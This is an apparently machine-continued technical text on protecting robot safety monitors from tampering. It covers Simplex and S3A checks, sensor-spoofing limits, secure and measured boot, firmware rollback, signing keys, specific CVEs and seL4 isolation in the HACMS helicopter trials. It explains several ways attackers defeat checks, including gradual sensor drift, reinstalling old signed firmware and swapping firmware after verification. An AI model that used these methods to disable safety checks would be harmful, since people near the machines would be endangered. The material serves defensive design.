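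Memory protection or a hypervisor, which divides one chip between separate operating systems, can prevent the main controller from accessing the safety check's memory. But the controller and the check still share a chip, and *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* warns that a fault in the processor core with the highest privileges may disrupt the power and clock settings of the entire chip.

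System-Level Simplex, a 2009 version of Simplex, moved the safety controller and decision module to their own field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for one task. An intruder with full control of the main computer can still send any command, but the decision module receives it as data to test. Separate chips may still share dependencies. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) stresses that dividing a system in the Simplex manner does not establish that its parts are independent. Engineers still have to analyse shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory.

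The most thorough separation takes software out of the final step. Many industrial motor drives have a function called safe torque off. A drive turns its motor by sending pulses to a power stage. In SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept*, pressing the emergency stop makes an external relay remove a 24-volt signal from the drive, and a two-channel circuit inside the drive then blocks the pulses. The motor then produces no torque, whatever speed the main controller requests.

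Safe torque off cuts power to the motor without applying the brakes, so a motor that is already turning coasts to a stop. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes its purpose as preventing an unintended start. If the rover's wheels roll freely and friction slows it at only 0.2 m/s², it needs 10.4 m to stop from 2 m/s instead of 1.4 m. If a monitor set for 1.4 m only cut the torque, the rover would hit the wall at about 1.9 m/s. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches safe torque off to the category of stop in which power is removed at once, and safe stop 1 to the category in which the drive brakes before it removes the power. Braking with the drive needs a working controller, however, so safe stop 1 relies on more parts that someone could tamper with. A brake that springs shut when its power fails works without the controller.

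A hard-wired cut can also depend on settings. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* warns that, depending on its parameters, the drive may restart by itself when the 24-volt signal returns. Someone who changes those parameters can make the motor restart as soon as a person releases the emergency stop button, though they can't keep it running during the stop.

| Where the check runs | What an intruder with full control of the main controller can still do |
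|---|---|
| Same program or operating system | Rewrite the check, stop it from running or command the motors directly |
| Isolated part of the same chip | Compete for shared resources and, with enough privilege, disturb the chip's power or clock |
| Separate processor or FPGA | Send bad commands for the check to test, and interfere through any shared sensor, supply or connection |
| Hard-wired power cut | Drive badly until something triggers the cut |

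The table assumes that every command to the motors passes through the check. A separate chip gives no protection if the main controller can reach the motors another way. Robots often carry commands on a shared cable that connects every unit, and a motor drive that acts on any correctly formatted message will act on one that never went through the decision module. Maintenance ports can also bypass the check. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture cannot be used where a decision module cannot be inserted between controller and machine, which rules out some existing equipment. For the delivery robot, the simplest remedy is a private cable from the check to the motor drives, with the drives' other inputs disconnected.

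Exemptions also create ways around a safety check. The requirements for Auto GCAS prevent it from acting during landing, during refuelling, at low speed and whenever a subsystem that supports it has failed. Pilots can also turn it off, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as important for winning their trust. These rules are sensible for an aircraft with a trained pilot, but on a robot whose main controller may be hostile, every signal that suspends the check is a way to disable it. For example, if the check suspends itself when the main controller reports a faulty sensor, an intruder who has taken over the main controller can disable the check with a false report, without needing access to the check itself.

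### S3A: watching the controller's timing

Mohan and colleagues built the Secure System Simplex Architecture, or S3A, to protect a machine even after an intruder gains administrator rights on its main computer. An ordinary Simplex monitor detects an intrusion only when the machine begins to move dangerously. S3A also measures how long the main controller's program takes to run. Control programs are often short and repetitive, so their run time is almost the same in every cycle, and extra instructions lengthen it.

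The prototype balanced a rod upright on a small cart. The complex controller ran 50 times a second on a desktop-class Intel processor under Linux. An FPGA held the safety controller, the decision module and a timing monitor, and all sensor readings and motor commands passed through it. The main computer sent the FPGA a short message whenever the control program started or finished, and further messages while the processor was idle, so that malicious code could not just wait for the idle time. The control program normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds to run. To allow for delays on the connection, the FPGA accepted run times from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds, and it switched to the safety controller if a run fell outside that range.

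To imitate an intrusion, the researchers inserted a loop of arithmetic into the control program. Even a single pass through the loop pushed the running time outside the normal range. The FPGA could detect a late message within 5.7 microseconds. For comparison, they took over the controller and applied full voltage to topple the rod, and a monitor that considered only the rod and cart needed five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to react. (The paper's table of results gives 10 milliseconds for this, which doesn't fit five cycles at 50 a second.)

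The speed is impressive, but the test was easy in some respects. The inserted loop was not disguised, whereas a careful intruder might send the timing messages on schedule while running other code. Mohan and colleagues recognise the danger of replayed evidence and suggest that the FPGA could read measurements such as instruction counts directly from the processor. Timing checks also cannot detect changed data. Replacing one number in the control program with another does not change its running time, and the same is true of the millions of numbers that determine what a neural network does.

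The method suits modern robots less well than it suits a balancing rod. Nesti and colleagues note that the hardware and software for running neural networks are designed for good average speed and have highly variable delays, and an intruder can hide more easily when the normal range is wide. S3A also assumed that trusted engineers would update the system rarely and never remotely, whereas manufacturers want to update delivery robots over the network. These objections do not apply to the underlying Simplex check, because it tests where the machine is going rather than what the computer is doing. But it protects only against dangers its designers listed. Stuxnet damaged motors by running them alternately too fast and too slow, and Mohan and colleagues concede that a decision module that did not monitor for this would not have stopped the attack.

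### A pendulum and a rover on shared chips

Nesti and colleagues wanted the same separation without a second computer, since small robots have little room or power to spare. They used a hypervisor to divide one chip into a "rich" domain, which ran a neural network under Linux, and a "safe" domain, which ran the monitor and the backup. Only the safe domain could access the motors. The network sent its output to the safe domain as a message, which the monitor could accept or ignore.

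Their first machine was a rotary pendulum, a rod that stays upright only while a motor keeps moving the arm beneath it. The monitor combined the angles and speeds of the rod and arm into a single index. While the index was below 1, the backup could certainly recover the rod. When the index reached 1, the monitor switched to the backup, and it returned control to the network only after the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching back and forth. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the backup took over and steadied it. The longest round trip from the safe domain through the network and back took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4 milliseconds available.

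The pendulum's monitor tested the current state rather than the predicted one. According to the paper, a full guarantee requires testing the predicted state, but the researchers omitted this because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious, and no unrecoverable command occurred in extensive experiments. Those experiments are reasonable evidence that the monitor can handle a network that makes occasional mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that it can handle an intruder, who could search for the one command that moves the rod from just inside the boundary to a state from which the backup cannot recover it.

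The second machine was a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, which the researchers sent along a 20-metre course through their laboratory's corridors. The safe domain read the lidar ten times a second and defined three zones by distance from obstacles. It capped speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next, and in the innermost zone it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The rover stopped short of a wall even when the main controller commanded nearly full speed. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

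The researchers also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands from outside, which raised the maximum commanded speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more than usual, but the monitor slowed it in the curves, and it reached the end without a collision or a safety stop. The researchers admit that this "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The simulation tested how the monitor responded to bad commands, not whether an intruder could break out of the rich domain.

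Two details of the rover's design weaken its protection against tampering. The side zones were small because larger ones would have caused constant stops in a corridor two metres wide. Their size was justified partly on the grounds that the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but that limit was part of the untrusted controller, and the simulated attack removed it. The safe domain also ran a reduced version of Linux, a robotics toolkit and the manufacturers' ready-made software for the lidar and motors. Any of that code could compromise the check, so all of it belonged to the trusted computing base, which was far too large to verify completely. The pendulum's safe domain, which ran a small real-time operating system, was much closer to the ideal.

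### An intact monitor with false readings

Perfect separation does not help if the monitor receives wrong measurements. Suppose someone makes the stopping-distance rover's lidar report every obstacle one metre farther away than it is, without altering the code, settings or wiring. The monitor hands over when the reading falls to 1.4 m, but the wall is then only 0.4 m away. The rover covers that distance during its reaction time and hits the wall at the full 2 m/s.

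If sensor readings reach the monitor through the main computer, an intruder in that computer can falsify them in software. S3A and the 2025 rover avoid this by connecting the monitor's sensors to the protected side. Those sensors can still be attacked from outside, for example with the hostile laser pulses mentioned earlier. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex pairing to perception, the software that interprets sensor data, and lets the learned and safety parts cooperate. This may help with accidental errors, but anything the safety part accepts from the learned part is another input an intruder could falsify.

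Systems like Auto GCAS can use what Hobbs and colleagues call "reasonableness checks", which reject readings outside a plausible range. A sudden jump of one metre would fail such a check. But an attacker who increases the error by one centimetre per reading, at ten readings a second, reaches one metre in ten seconds. Each step is only 5% of the distance the rover travels between readings, and random faults rarely produce such a steady drift.

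Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, worked out when a monitor can cope with an attacker who controls some of its measurements. The condition uses the idea of observability: a system is observable if someone who knows how it behaves can work out its state from a series of measurements. It is 2*q*-sparse observable if this remains possible after the removal of any 2*q* measurement channels. Al-Eryani proved that, when the measurements contain no noise, a monitor that intervenes only when the state has really left its permitted region can guarantee safety against *q* corrupted channels if and only if the system is 2*q*-sparse observable. (The "only if" half also requires that the untrusted controller can actually drive the system into the states that the corrupted channels hide.)

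Rangefinders that all measure the same distance illustrate the factor of two. If two of them read 3 m and 0.5 m and one may be false, the readings don't show which. Removing two channels leaves none, so the condition fails for *q* = 1. With three rangefinders, one remains after any two are removed, and in practice a majority vote rejects the false reading. Tolerating two false rangefinders takes five. The mathematics is harder for channels that measure different things, but the factor of two arises for the same reason. The attacker alters *q* channels so that the readings fit a harmless state in which some other *q* channels are the false ones.

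Al-Eryani derived the results for mobile radio networks, where a learned controller shifts load between cells and the danger is overload. Some measurements came from customers' handsets, which an attacker could own, and others from counters inside the base stations, which were assumed to be out of reach. The condition is easier to meet if the monitor needs only part of the state. In a simulated ring of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it needed the load of every cell, and three if it needed only the total. Trusted channels made a larger difference. Once three counters could determine the state by themselves, the monitor could ignore the handset channels, even if all six were false.

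When the condition fails, a monitor can still preserve safety by acting on the worst state that fits the readings. If one rangefinder reads 3 m and another reads 0.5 m, it would act on the 0.5 m reading and brake. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings never intervened, and the load deviation grew to more than 50 times the safe limit. A monitor that assumed the worst state kept the deviation at 58% of the limit. However, this approach lets the attacker trigger the backup at will. If the backup is a stop, anyone who can falsify one rangefinder can halt the robot.

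The argument about indistinguishable states applies unchanged to robots, since no monitor can distinguish two situations that give it identical readings. The numerical results do not apply, because they come from a simplified linear model with a fixed set of corrupted channels, while a robot skids, turns and meets obstacles that no model predicted. Trusted channels are also harder to find on a pavement. A sensor sealed inside a wheel is nearly as trustworthy as a counter inside a base station, but it measures only the robot's own motion. To measure the distance to a pedestrian, a robot must rely on light, sound or radio waves from its surroundings, which a nearby attacker can also produce.

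## Verifying software at start-up and during updates

A monitor on its own chip protects people only while the chip runs the firmware that engineers verified. Firmware is usually stored in flash memory, which a program or a person with a cable can rewrite, and changes persist after a restart. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting altered firmware. Measured boot lets the altered firmware start but leaves a record that the firmware cannot erase.

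### Secure boot, step by step

In secure boot, each piece of software runs only after an earlier piece has verified its digital signature. The chip's maker builds the first piece, the root of trust, into read-only memory (ROM) on the chip, so no update can change it.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that companies build into larger chips. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy that assessed it for Microsoft, describes it as a design for data-centre server chips rather than robots, but a delivery robot's safety chip could start in much the same way. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of its ROM, sets out the main steps:

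1. The ROM code clears the working memory and loads the firmware's manifest, which contains public keys, signatures and a table of contents.
2. Since the keys arrive with the firmware, an intruder could supply his own. The ROM therefore computes a fingerprint of the manufacturer's list of keys and compares it with a 384-bit fingerprint in the chip's fuses, tiny links that the factory burns once and nobody can restore. If the two differ, the boot fails.
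3. The ROM checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the key in use, then verifies the signature on the manifest's header.
4. The header contains a hash of the table of contents, which in turn contains a hash of each piece of firmware. One signed header therefore covers everything, and a change to any byte of the firmware produces a mismatch.
5. If everything matches, the ROM starts the first piece of replaceable firmware.

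On a larger computer the chain continues, with a boot loader verifying the operating system before starting it. The fuses hold a fingerprint instead of the keys themselves because fuses take up space on the chip. One of Caliptra's post-quantum public keys is 2,592 bytes long and would need 54 times as many fuses as the fingerprint. The verification routine for that type of key also reports success and failure as two 32-bit patterns that differ in every bit, so one flipped bit cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance. (A determined attacker with physical access can do more than flip one bit, as a later section explains.)

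A failed boot leaves the chip idle, which is safe only if the machine is safe without the chip running. For the delivery robot, designers can wire the motor drives to produce torque only while they receive a steady signal from the safety chip. If verification fails, the chip sends no signal and the robot stays at the kerb. A drone needs a different arrangement, because a watchdog timer may restart its flight controller in mid-air. Its designers might keep a second verified copy of the firmware that the boot code can load if the first fails.

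### Measured boot and the record it leaves

In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage, called a measurement, and adds it to a special register before starting that stage. Software cannot write a value of its choice to the register. It can only extend it, by the rule

new register = *H*(old register || measurement)

where *H* is a cryptographic hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end.

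Suppose the robot starts a boot loader, then the speed check, then the navigation software, with measurements *b*, *s* and *n*. The register starts at 0 and takes these values:

- *R*₁ = *H*(0 || *b*), which the ROM records before it starts the boot loader
- *R*₂ = *H*(*R*₁ || *s*), which the boot loader records before it starts the speed check
- *R*₃ = *H*(*R*₂ || *n*), which the speed check records before it starts the navigation software

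Anyone with the genuine software can calculate *R*₃ and compare it with the register. If someone has altered the speed check, its measurement is *s*′, and the boot loader records *H*(*R*₁ || *s*′) before the altered code runs. That code can add measurements but cannot remove its own. To make the register end at *R*₃, it would have to find an *x* for which *H*(*H*(*R*₁ || *s*′) || *x*) equals *R*₃. This is infeasible if *H* is one-way, and would take about 2<sup>384</sup> attempts with an ideal 384-bit hash. Restarting the chip resets the register to 0, but the boot loader then measures the altered check again.

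The argument holds only if every measuring stage records its measurements correctly. An altered boot loader could record *s* after loading something else, but the ROM would already have recorded the altered boot loader, so an undetected false record would have to begin in the ROM. There must also be no other way to return the register to 0. Caliptra has one operation that clears a register and another that locks a register against clearing.

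A robot that uses only measured boot will still drive with an altered speed check. The boot record protects people only if someone reads it and acts on it, so the robot needs a protocol for reporting it to an outside party. Measured boot is more flexible than secure boot, which needs a signature on everything it allows. It can record settings that differ between robots, or software that an owner has installed legitimately, and whoever reads the record can decide whether they are acceptable. Designers can use both, with secure boot for the safety check and measured boot for the rest.

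### Old firmware with a valid signature

Signed updates extend the protection of secure boot to firmware installed later. The robot verifies the manufacturer's signature on new firmware before installing it and again at each start. The signed data should specify the robot model, because genuine firmware for a heavier model may be written for different brakes.

Suppose version 7 of the speed check compares only forward speed with the limit, so the robot can reverse at any speed. The manufacturer fixes this in version 8. But version 7 still has a valid signature, so an intruder can reinstall it and restore the flaw without stealing a signing key.

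A rollback counter, a number that can only rise and is often stored in fuses, prevents a device from starting outdated signed software. Each signed release contains a security version number, and the boot code rejects any release whose number is below the counter. After a robot installs version 8 and raises the counter, version 7 no longer starts. Caliptra keeps the security version separate from the ordinary release number, so an operator can return to the previous release after a harmless fault if both have the same security version. Caliptra reserves 128 fuse bits for the counter, which would allow 128 increases if each burned one fuse. Another fuse disables the comparison, so it is also part of the trusted computing base.

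The boot code must also use the same data it checked. Aqua Security describes a flaw in the boot loader of ESP-IDF, the development software for a common family of microcontrollers. The boot loader compared version numbers before it loaded the application from flash memory. Someone with physical access to the flash could change its contents between the two steps and start an older version, even if the memory was encrypted. The developers fixed this in versions 4.4.7 and 5.2.1.

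### Updates that survive a flat battery

If a robot's battery dies while it is overwriting its only copy of the safety check, the robot has no working check left. Two-slot updates avoid this. The robot runs from slot A while it writes the new firmware to slot B. After verifying B, it changes a marker that determines which slot the boot code tries first. If power fails during the write, the marker still points to A, and if it fails later, B is already complete. The marker change must also be all-or-nothing, which designers can achieve by keeping two numbered copies of the marker and using the newest intact one.

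New firmware can crash even if it is genuine and complete. The boot code therefore goes back to slot A unless the new firmware confirms within, for example, three starts that it works. The robot must not raise the rollback counter until it has that confirmation. If it raised the counter first and the new firmware then crashed, the old version would count as too old and the robot would have nothing to run.

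The flawed version 7 remains usable until the trial succeeds, so an intruder who can make every trial fail, perhaps by cutting the power at the right moment, can keep the robot on that version indefinitely. The manufacturer could set a deadline after which version 7 no longer enables the motors, but it would have to build that deadline into version 7 from the beginning.

### Signing the numbers as well as the code

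Calibration data and limits need their own signatures. The rover that braked at 2 m/s² hit a wall because someone had changed one stored number, and a signature on its code would not have prevented that. The signed file should include the robot's serial number, so that nobody can reuse a valid file from a robot with better brakes. It should also include a counter, so that nobody can restore last year's values after the brakes have worn.

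Firmware is the same for the whole fleet, but calibration differs for every robot and changes in the workshop. It is better to give each workshop a signing key that the robot accepts only for certain calibration values within certain ranges. If only the head office could sign, a technician who fits new wheels would have to wait for a signature. If workshop keys could sign anything, a thief could get full signing power from any of hundreds of workshops.

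The ranges have to be narrow. Suppose the rover accepts any wheel diameter within 10% of the standard one, and someone with a workshop key enters a value 10% too small. At a true 2 m/s, the monitor calculates 1.8 m/s and hands over 1.17 m from the wall instead of 1.4 m. Even though every signature is valid, the rover still hits the wall, at about 1 m/s rather than the 1.9 m/s that resulted from halving the diameter.

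### Keys as the weak point

If a thief steals the manufacturer's private key and signs firmware with it, even a ROM with no flaws will accept that firmware. All 10,000 robots can safely share the public key, but any secret stored in them, such as a maintenance-port password, should be different in each robot.

Using a separate signing key for each robot has limited benefit. A manufacturer with 10,000 robots would have to sign every release 10,000 times and would probably keep all the private keys in the same place, where they could be taken in a single theft. Manufacturers can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-responsive box that signs data without releasing the key, and by requiring two employees to approve each signature. The module protects the key from being copied, but it can still be misused because it signs whatever authorised people submit.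 Test keys are also a hazard because developers use them every day to sign experimental firmware and many people have access to them. Secure boot is therefore of no use on a robot that leaves the factory still accepting a test key.

Caliptra's manifest can hold signatures from both the manufacturer and the machine's owner, each of whom signs once with an elliptic-curve method and once with a post-quantum one. If the ROM enforces all of them, an attacker who steals one key or breaks one method still can't forge the full set of signatures.

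Revocation makes the robot reject a stolen key. In Caliptra, the fingerprint in the fuses covers a list of up to four elliptic-curve keys, and a four-bit mask, also in fuses, marks the revoked ones. Burning a bit revokes a key permanently, so a manufacturer with four keys can revoke three and still have one left. A robot that hasn't received the revocation, for example because it has been offline since the theft, still accepts the stolen key.

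An open debug port can let someone bypass the protection these keys provide. Engineers use the port during development to halt the processor and read or change its memory. If it is still open after production, anyone with a cable can alter the safety check after secure boot has approved it. Disabling the port permanently is safest, but then the manufacturer cannot use it to examine a robot that has injured someone. Caliptra's ROM instead allows an authenticated unlock. The chip sends its identity and a 384-bit random number, and the engineer's equipment must return an authorised token. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old token.

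*CVE-2026-11836*, an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, describes a fault in this procedure. A chip could accept an unlock token that the authority had issued for a different chip if both used the same unlock key. Chips with a different key were not affected, so the extent of the damage depended on how widely the manufacturer had shared the key.

### Unitree's update packages

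Unitree, which sells four-legged and humanoid robots, encrypted its firmware updates. However, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the key material was available to an attacker "or anyone paying attention". An unauthorised person could therefore alter an update, and a robot would accept it as genuine. As of 26 February 2026, the weakness appeared to affect all of Unitree's products, including the four-legged Go2. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes it as the use of a hard-coded cryptographic key.

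A robot needs evidence of who made an update, and encryption only hides the update's contents. If the same key encrypts and decrypts updates, anyone who extracts it from a robot can forge them. Digital signatures prevent this because the robot stores only the public key, which can verify a signature but not create one.

When the advisory came out, nobody had publicly documented a way to insert altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reproduces a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which assumes that the attacker has local access and that a user takes some action. The weakness was therefore not a demonstrated way to take over a fleet remotely. (Researchers have taken over Unitree robots wirelessly by another route, discussed with the cases later.) The lack of a documented secret method is less reassuring when the attacker is the owner, because an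 owner who installs altered firmware to make a robot faster already knows about it. However, the advisory does not report that anyone used the weakness to remove a safety limit.

### A gap between checking and loading in Caliptra

The flaw in Caliptra was much harder to see than Unitree's basic mistake with keys, and it was in a design that specialists had built for exactly this purpose. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, published by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team on 2 December 2026, describes using language models to look for logic bugs, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, a model found the Caliptra bug while reviewing source code. The bug broke the implicit rule that the ROM loads the same firmware it has just verified.

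OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) explains how the rule failed. During an update, new firmware waits in a staging area, a region of memory outside Caliptra. The ROM accepted the address of this area without checking it against the configured one. Malicious firmware on another processor in the same chip could therefore supply the address of memory it could write to, let the ROM verify genuine firmware there, and replace that firmware before the ROM loaded it. The ESP-IDF boot loader had the same kind of gap. In Caliptra, the gap also defeated measured boot, because the chip kept reporting the hash of the firmware it had verified, not the firmware it was running.

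OSV rates the flaw as medium, at 5.7 out of 10, partly because the attacker must already control the other processor's firmware and that processor must have access to unprotected memory. These conditions are hard to meet in a data centre. They would be much easier to meet in a robot whose safety chip fetched its updates through memory shared with the main controller, since an intruder in the main controller is one of the attackers the safety check is meant to withstand. Designers can close such gaps by copying the firmware into private memory, then verifying and running that copy.

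The flaw was public before Anthropic described it, since OSV's record dates from 4 August 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 as affected and 2.1.2 as unaffected. NCC Group assessed a much earlier version of the project in August and September 2023.

Ordinary testing tends to miss logic bugs because they don't crash the program. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how the team compared its methods on 21 known logic bugs in other software. When the model had only the source code, code review found 11 bugs and informal proofs of correctness found eight, while fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs, found none. When the researchers also told the model which rule the code should obey, the proofs found all 21, code review found 20, and fuzzing found one. Designers of a safety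 check could apply this result by writing down the rules its code should obey, including those that seem too obvious to state.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Signed firmware can still be faulty. Version 7 of the speed check passed every verification, but the robot still reversed at full speed. A real example on a larger scale is a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project that most server firmware is built on. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that the flaw had been in the code for 18 years. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) places it in the part that loads an operating system over a network, and reports that Google's researchers used it in laboratory tests to get past Secure Boot, the version of secure boot in PCs and servers. The flawed code was part of the firmware that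 carried out the Secure Boot check.

Secure boot verifies firmware only at start-up. If an intruder exploits a bug in a robot's network software five minutes later, the altered code is in working memory while the copy in flash is still genuine. The signature remains valid and the measurement register still has the expected value. A robot that runs for three weeks without restarting may run altered code for almost all of that time. Restarting it every night would remove anything that exists only in working memory, but the intruder could exploit the same bug again. Preventing changes while the software runs requires other measures, such as memory protection.

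### A check nobody can change and a check that needs repair

A safety check in ROM is immune to forged updates, stolen keys and dishonest employees with access to the signing system. But any flaw in the check remains in every robot until someone replaces the chip.

In 2026, Caliptra had one flaw in its replaceable firmware and another in its ROM. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) describes the firmware flaw, which misread the result of a function and so allowed another processor's new firmware to skip verification. Operators could correct it by installing version 2.0.2 or 2.1.1. Version 2.1.2 of the ROM fixes the ROM flaw only in chips not yet manufactured. Both flaws were in code that handles updates, so making Caliptra repairable had also added places for flaws.

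Fixes also take time to reach devices. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Google found the EDK II flaw in May and Anthropic found it independently in early September. The project adopted a fix on 15 October, and the server maker HPE lists fixed firmware dated 11 to 13 November. Anthropic expected the fix to take months to reach machines in use, and The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that manufacturers were still releasing updates in December.

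A rough calculation shows when each choice is better. Suppose a robot lasts ten years, and let *f* be the probability that someone finds a serious flaw in the check during that time and *k* the probability that someone abuses the update route. Assume that either event happens halfway through on average and puts the check out of action. A fixed check stays out of action for the remaining five years, so *q*, the share of time it is disabled, is 0.5*f*. With an updatable check, the manufacturer corrects a flaw in three months, but an intruder who has abused the update route blocks all further updates, which gives *q* = 0.025*f* + 0.5*k*. With *k* at 1%, illustrative values of *f* give the following results:

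| Type of check | *q* if fixed for life | *q* if updatable |
|---|---|---|
| Large monitor, *f* = 5% | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Fifty-line speed limit, *f* = 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

A fixed check is better than one that can be updated when a serious flaw in the check is less likely than abuse of the update route, which is plausible only for very small checks. This is a practical reason for James P. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify, because engineers can more safely make a check permanent if they can examine it completely. Code in ROM is not always small enough for this. The Caliptra ROM, for example, has to handle several signature methods, updates and debugging.

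Designers can also divide the check into a fixed part and an updatable part. The delivery robot might have a fixed ceiling of 3 m/s in hardware and an updatable limit of 1.5 m/s below it. The manufacturer can then correct or tighten the lower limit remotely, while a thief with the signing key can raise the robot's speed only to 3 m/s. At that speed the robot still has four times the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 m/s, so the ceiling limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. The ceiling also has to suit every use the robot will ever have. If an operator later wants to run the same robot at 5 m/s in an empty warehouse, the robot will need a new chip.

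## Protecting a safety check that shares a chip with other software

Many small devices have no room or budget for a separate safety processor. Their safety check shares one chip with radio, logging and navigation software, and a flaw in any of these programs can give an attacker access after start-up. Chip and software designers can isolate programs on one processor in several ways.

### Dividing up the memory

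On a basic microcontroller, every program can read and write every address. Motors and sensors have addresses too, and a program sets a motor's speed by writing a number to the motor's address. A flaw in the radio code can therefore let an intruder change the stored speed limit and control the motor directly.

A memory protection unit (MPU) is a circuit that compares each address the processor uses with a short list of regions, often eight or sixteen. The list specifies whether programs may read each region, write to it or run code from it. Only code in the processor's privileged mode, usually a small operating system, can change the list. If unprivileged radio software tries to overwrite the speed limit, the circuit blocks the write and the processor jumps to an error routine. Because privileged software can change the list, the check's trusted computing base includes all of that software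 as well as the chip and the list. Developers of small devices often run everything in privileged mode for simplicity, and the MPU then protects very little.

RISC-V, an open processor design that any chipmaker can use, has a similar circuit called physical memory protection (PMP), which adds a lock. Once the boot code locks an entry in the list, no software can change it until the chip restarts, and the entry applies even to code with the highest privilege. If the boot code locks the region that holds the check and its limit as read-only, an intruder who later gains full privilege cannot rewrite either of them, but could still stop the processor from running the check.

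Both circuits usually monitor only the processor. A direct memory access (DMA) controller, which copies data between devices and memory without passing it through the processor, can bypass them. Designers need either a second filter for DMA or a rule that only trusted code may program the controller.

Arm's TrustZone divides the whole chip into a secure world and a non-secure one. In the microcontroller version, non-secure code can enter secure code only at marked entry points. Designers can also assign devices to the secure world. If the motor's registers belong there, the navigation software can turn the wheels only through the check, which satisfies the requirement that the check is always invoked. However, there is only one secure world, and manufacturers also use it for encryption keys, update code and the chip supplier's own routines. A flaw in any other software there exposes the check.

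A hypervisor gives each operating system its own memory, processor cores and devices. The hypervisor Nesti and colleagues used for their pendulum and rover can also reserve parts of the processor's cache and a share of the memory bandwidth, because heavy use by other software could otherwise slow the monitor down. The safe domain took up one processor core on the pendulum and two on the rover. Each port had to belong to a single domain, which complicated testing. The trusted computing base consists of the chip, the hypervisor, its configuration and everything inside the safe domain.

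Separation kernels take the same idea further. The computer scientist John Rushby described them in 1981 as a way to make the partitions of one machine behave like separate computers, connected only by the channels the designer specifies. Such a kernel does so little that engineers have a realistic chance of verifying all of it.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4, the kernel with the computer-checked proof of 2009, can serve as a separation kernel or a hypervisor. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. At the usual rate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, a mainstream system contains thousands of faults. seL4 is small because it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary unprivileged programs.

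A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and the program's rights to it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the kernel's developers, describes proofs that no component can gain more authority than the access policy allows or modify data that the policy does not let it modify. If the policy allows a robot's navigation software only to send messages to the speed check, an intruder who takes over that software can send bad messages but cannot change the speed limit.

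Further proofs connect these theorems to the kernel's C code. On some processors, the proofs extend to the binary code that the chip runs, so a faulty compiler cannot invalidate them. According to Heiser, the original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that the boot code and a small amount of assembly code are correct, and that the kernel runs on a single processor core.

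### The helicopter trials

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested seL4 against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The main test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Its flight computer steers, and its mission computer communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. In 2013 a red team hired by DARPA broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

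Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4. They used Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors, to rewrite the parts that guide the flight, and added a component that authenticates commands from the ground. They left the camera software and the data recorder largely unchanged and ran each in its own Linux virtual machine.

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The testers then received administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken in. They also had all the code and documentation. From the camera they tried to reach the helicopter's other systems and disrupt its operation, but could not get out of their partition, either on the ground or in flight.

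Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, describes two attacks planned for the last demonstration flight, on 9 February 2017. The first used an infected maintenance device plugged into the data recorder's USB socket. On the original software, the virus reached the camera and made it fold away, but on the rebuilt version it stayed in the data recorder's partition.

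In the second attack, the helicopter was in a mode that makes it circle whatever the camera is pointed at, and Boeing altered the camera software to report a false target outside the permitted area. Isolation cannot prevent this, because the camera is supposed to send target positions. The defence was a geofence that also took the aircraft's velocity into account and commanded it to circle inside the boundary. A device therefore needs a safety check as well as the isolation that keeps the check intact. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly describes an attack model that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring on its own.

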